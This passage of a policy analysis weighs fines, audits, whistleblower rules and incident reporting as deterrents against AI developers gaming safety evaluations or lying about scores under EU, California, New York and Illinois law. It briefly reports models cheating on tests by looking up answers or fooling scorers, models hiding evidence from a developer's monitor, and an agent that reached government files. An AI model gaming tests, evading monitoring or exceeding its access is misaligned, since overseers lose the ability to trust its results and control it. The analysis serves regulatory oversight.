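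The maximum fine is the same for gaming an evaluation as for lying about it, so the Commission has to fine gaming alone below the maximum if it wants to penalise lying further. Suppose the maximum is $600 million. If the Commission imposed the full amount for gaming, a builder under questioning could lie without risking a larger fine. If it fined gaming $200 million and gaming followed by a lie $600 million, lying would reduce the expected fine only if the builder put the chance of exposure below one in three. However, a $200 million fine deters a builder who would save $35 million by gaming only when the chance of detection is at least 17.5 percent. The Commission might avoid this problem by fining the two offences separately, but Article 101 doesn't make clear whether it can.

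The July 2026 rules also allow the Commission to reopen proceedings that it dropped because of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

The Commission generally has five years from the offence to impose a fine. If the offence continues, the five years begin when it stops, so a company that cheated for seven years, as Volkswagen did, could still be fined. An investigation restarts the five-year period, normally up to a limit of ten years. A builder that gamed a single test could wait for the period to expire. If its chance of exposure is 2 percent a year, the chance is about 10 percent over five years and 18 percent over ten.

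The builder has some protection against false accusations. The Commission has to send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to submit a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The builder can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The possibility of an increase should discourage some builders from appealing just to gain time.

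### False statements in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning builders that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions and much of the same wording.

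Both laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must also write and publish a safety framework, and they may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it.

The ban doesn't cover statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A builder that sincerely believes its score but never checked whether the test questions were in its training data has acted in good faith, but perhaps not reasonably. The exception therefore works much like the EU's negligence standard.

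"Catastrophic risk" refers only to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The ban could therefore cover a false score on a nerve agent test, but it would not cover one on how a chatbot responds to suicidal users, however many people relied on it.

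A large builder can't avoid the ban by keeping quiet about its tests, because when it releases a new frontier model it has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. If it publishes a score that it raised with leaked questions without mentioning them, it risks making a misleading statement. But it could disclose that it used the questions, as Meta disclosed that its leaderboard entry was an experimental version. Readers could then discount the score, but the disclosure wouldn't make the model safer.

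The penalty clauses are narrower than the bans because they let the state's attorney general seek a penalty only from a large frontier developer. A builder with $400 million in revenue that lies about a test breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under either clause. Smaller companies can also build dangerous models, and they may be the most tempted to skip expensive safety work.

Neither law gives the state a right to test a model, so refusing access is not an offence in itself. A large builder must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If it promises outside evaluators access there and then refuses, the state could penalise it for breaking its own framework. Builders may black out parts of the documents they publish, for example to protect trade secrets, but they must keep the full versions for five years, so an attorney general who later suspects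 a false score should at least be able to ask for those.

New York separately penalizes large developers for leaving false information uncorrected, a kind of rule that might have stopped Ernst & Young from staying silent. A large developer has to file a statement with details such as its owners and contacts, and it can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to correct a false statement. The rule doesn't cover test results, and a year's delay would cost only $365,000.

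### When a model's cheating becomes a reportable incident

California and New York both require builders to report critical safety incidents. These include a model using deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition excludes such behaviour in a test designed to provoke it.

Most of the cheating that AISI and METR recorded would probably not count as a reportable incident, because looking up an answer or fooling an automatic scorer doesn't get around the developer's controls. A model that hides evidence from its developer's monitor during ordinary work might count. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has happened. A large developer that fails to report faces the same maximum fines as one that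 makes a false statement.

### The legislatures lowered the caps

Both states originally considered much larger penalties. During SB 53's passage, California lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the exception for statements made in good faith, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment cut both caps by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The caps had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

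The reductions matter less for deterrence than they seem to. Even the original $30 million would not have deterred the builder in the worked example from gaming once, because gaming saves that builder $35 million.

### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois relies more on outside auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million will have to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

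The audits should make it harder for a builder to claim that it follows a framework when it doesn't. But if the builder hires the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please its client, as it did under Gujarat's original system. Screening for conflicts of interest can exclude an auditor that owns shares in the builder, but it can't remove the auditor's wish to be hired again. Illinois could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself and having someone else repeat part of their work.

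California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026. CIO Dive reports that Senate Bill 813 sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

*SB 813*, a California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes one kind of audit that checks whether a system complies with state law and another that assesses it against an advanced safety standard. The second kind could be more useful against gaming, because a builder can comply with a law about publishing documents while its model remains unsafe. A register of auditors could also let the state penalize dishonest ones by removing them, provided it has the power to do so and builders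 need a registered auditor for something.

Employees can expose gaming that an auditor misses. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a violation to the attorney general, if those employees handle serious safety risks. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. Illinois has similar rules, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no protection for whistleblowers. This seems a serious omission, since insiders who became suspicious helped expose both the KPMG leak and the exam cheating at its Dutch firm.

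### Are the fines large enough?

A fine deters gaming only if it is at least as large as the amount the builder saves by gaming, divided by the probability of detection. If gaming saves $35 million, a fine capped at $1 million is too small to deter it, even if the state catches every offender. Under that cap, the fine for a single violation could deter only gaming that saves the builder less than $1 million.

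A prosecutor could try to count many violations. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the fines have to total $350 million, which would take 350 violations in California or 118 in New York, all at the maximum fine. Neither law specifies how to count violations. A court might treat a false score as one violation or count every document that repeats it, but it is unlikely to find hundreds.

The EU's cap grows with the builder. The next table treats euros and dollars as equal.

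| Builder's annual turnover | Maximum fine under Article 101 | Detection probability needed to deter a saving of 35 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 15 million | cannot deter |
| 2 billion | 60 million | 58% |
| 10 billion | 300 million | 12% |
| 20 billion | 600 million | 6% |
| 50 billion | 1,500 million | 2.3% |

The maximum fine is smaller than the saving from gaming for companies with a turnover below about 1.2 billion. The law therefore looks much better at deterring large companies than small ones, but this is partly because the table uses the same saving for all of them. A company with a turnover of 50 billion probably saves more by gaming if it has more models to make safe. If the saving grew in proportion to turnover, the detection probability needed to deter gaming would be about 6 percent for every builder with a turnover above 0.5 billion.

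The table also assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. Volkswagen's civil penalty was 6.6 percent of the legal maximum. If the Commission imposed the same share of $600 million, the fine would be about $40 million and the detection probability would have to reach 88 percent.

On the other hand, the calculation leaves out several other consequences of getting caught. A regulator that discovers one gamed test may check the builder's earlier ones, as the FDA did with generic drug makers. Suppose a builder games five tests, each with an independent one in ten chance of detection, and the first discovery exposes all five. The regulator then has a 41 percent chance of discovering at least one, so the necessary fine per test falls from $350 million to about $85 million. The EU's cap would allow a fine that large for more builders, but the American caps would still be too low.

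Losing access to the European market could cost a builder more than any fine. In serious cases, the Commission can ask a builder to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If there is a risk of serious damage and the builder appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can also order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and these may include keeping the model off the market. If a model earns $50 million a month in profit in Europe (an invented figure), seven months off the market costs its builder as much as a $350 million fine. But European customers would lose the model too, which gives the builder leverage, and the Commission may hesitate for the same reasons that the FDA hesitated to debar firms.

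Private suits also add to the cost. Bolar paid SmithKline $40 million, four times its criminal fine. New York's law doesn't give individuals a right to sue over violations, and only the attorney general can recover California's penalty. But both laws leave other legal duties in place, so a customer or rival could still try to sue under those. Damage to a builder's reputation is a less reliable deterrent, since Volkswagen's sales barely fell.

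### Voluntary testing in the United States and a bill in Australia

Federal review of AI models in the United States is voluntary. Mills reports that builders can submit a model to a body within NIST for a 30-day review of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The executive order behind the scheme rules out compulsory licensing or approval, so a builder that feared a penalty for a suspicious result could decline to submit its model. By November 2026 the reviewers' independence was also in doubt, because the Associated Press had reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

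The Australian government's proposed AI Standards legislation would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and to notify the government quickly of incidents. The bill had not passed by 11 November 2026. According to Mills, officials argued that voluntary rules were not enough, citing an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into government files linked to an old Medicare data portal. Mills' article puts the start of the EU's power to demand access a year too early, so its account of the Australian bill may also contain mistakes.

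California and New York let a builder choose whether outsiders test its model. A right to independent evaluation would remove that choice, but its value would depend on what happens to a builder that delays or hands over a version made specially for the test.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The duties had already applied to new models for a year, while builders of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers if these don't settle its concerns.

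Starting with a dialogue makes sense while builders are still learning the rules, and it lets an honest builder correct a mistake without a legal battle. But it also weakens the deterrent for dishonest builders. Suppose the AI Office discovers one gamed test in ten and settles three quarters of those cases through dialogue, without a fine. The chance of a fine is then 2.5 percent, so the fine would have to be $1.4 billion to deter a builder who saves $35 million by gaming a test. That is more than twice the maximum fine for a builder with a turnover of $20 billion. The AI Office could keep dialogue for unclear rules and honest errors, and announce that it will go straight to formal proceedings when it suspects deception.

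The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI violated California's SB 53 at least three times in 2026 (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI published the framework that the law requires. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to give the model a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any of these tiers.

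OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied, and that it shares its findings in its safety frameworks and the reports it publishes with each model. It had assessed the models under its older internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. The company says the newer framework explains how its existing practices meet particular legal requirements. The Midas Project replies that the older rules include no assessment of loss of control, one of the four risks OpenAI promised to assess.

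The complaint is about missing assessments, not gamed ones. The Midas Project could find the gap by comparing public documents, but it would have needed inside information to discover that OpenAI had trained on test questions, which nobody has alleged here. If the attorney general took up the case and a court counted one violation per release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Counting each missing tier separately would make 12 violations and raise the maximum to $12 million.

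The case also shows a weakness in penalising builders for breaking rules they write themselves. OpenAI would have been safer from this accusation if its framework had promised less. A builder that commits to checking its training data for leaked questions takes on a legal risk that a rival promising only "appropriate testing" mostly avoids. New York's law, unlike California's, requires builders to describe their approach "in detail", which may help. A state could remove the advantage of being vague by writing a few minimum commitments into the law, such as searching for leaked questions and testing the version that customers will use.
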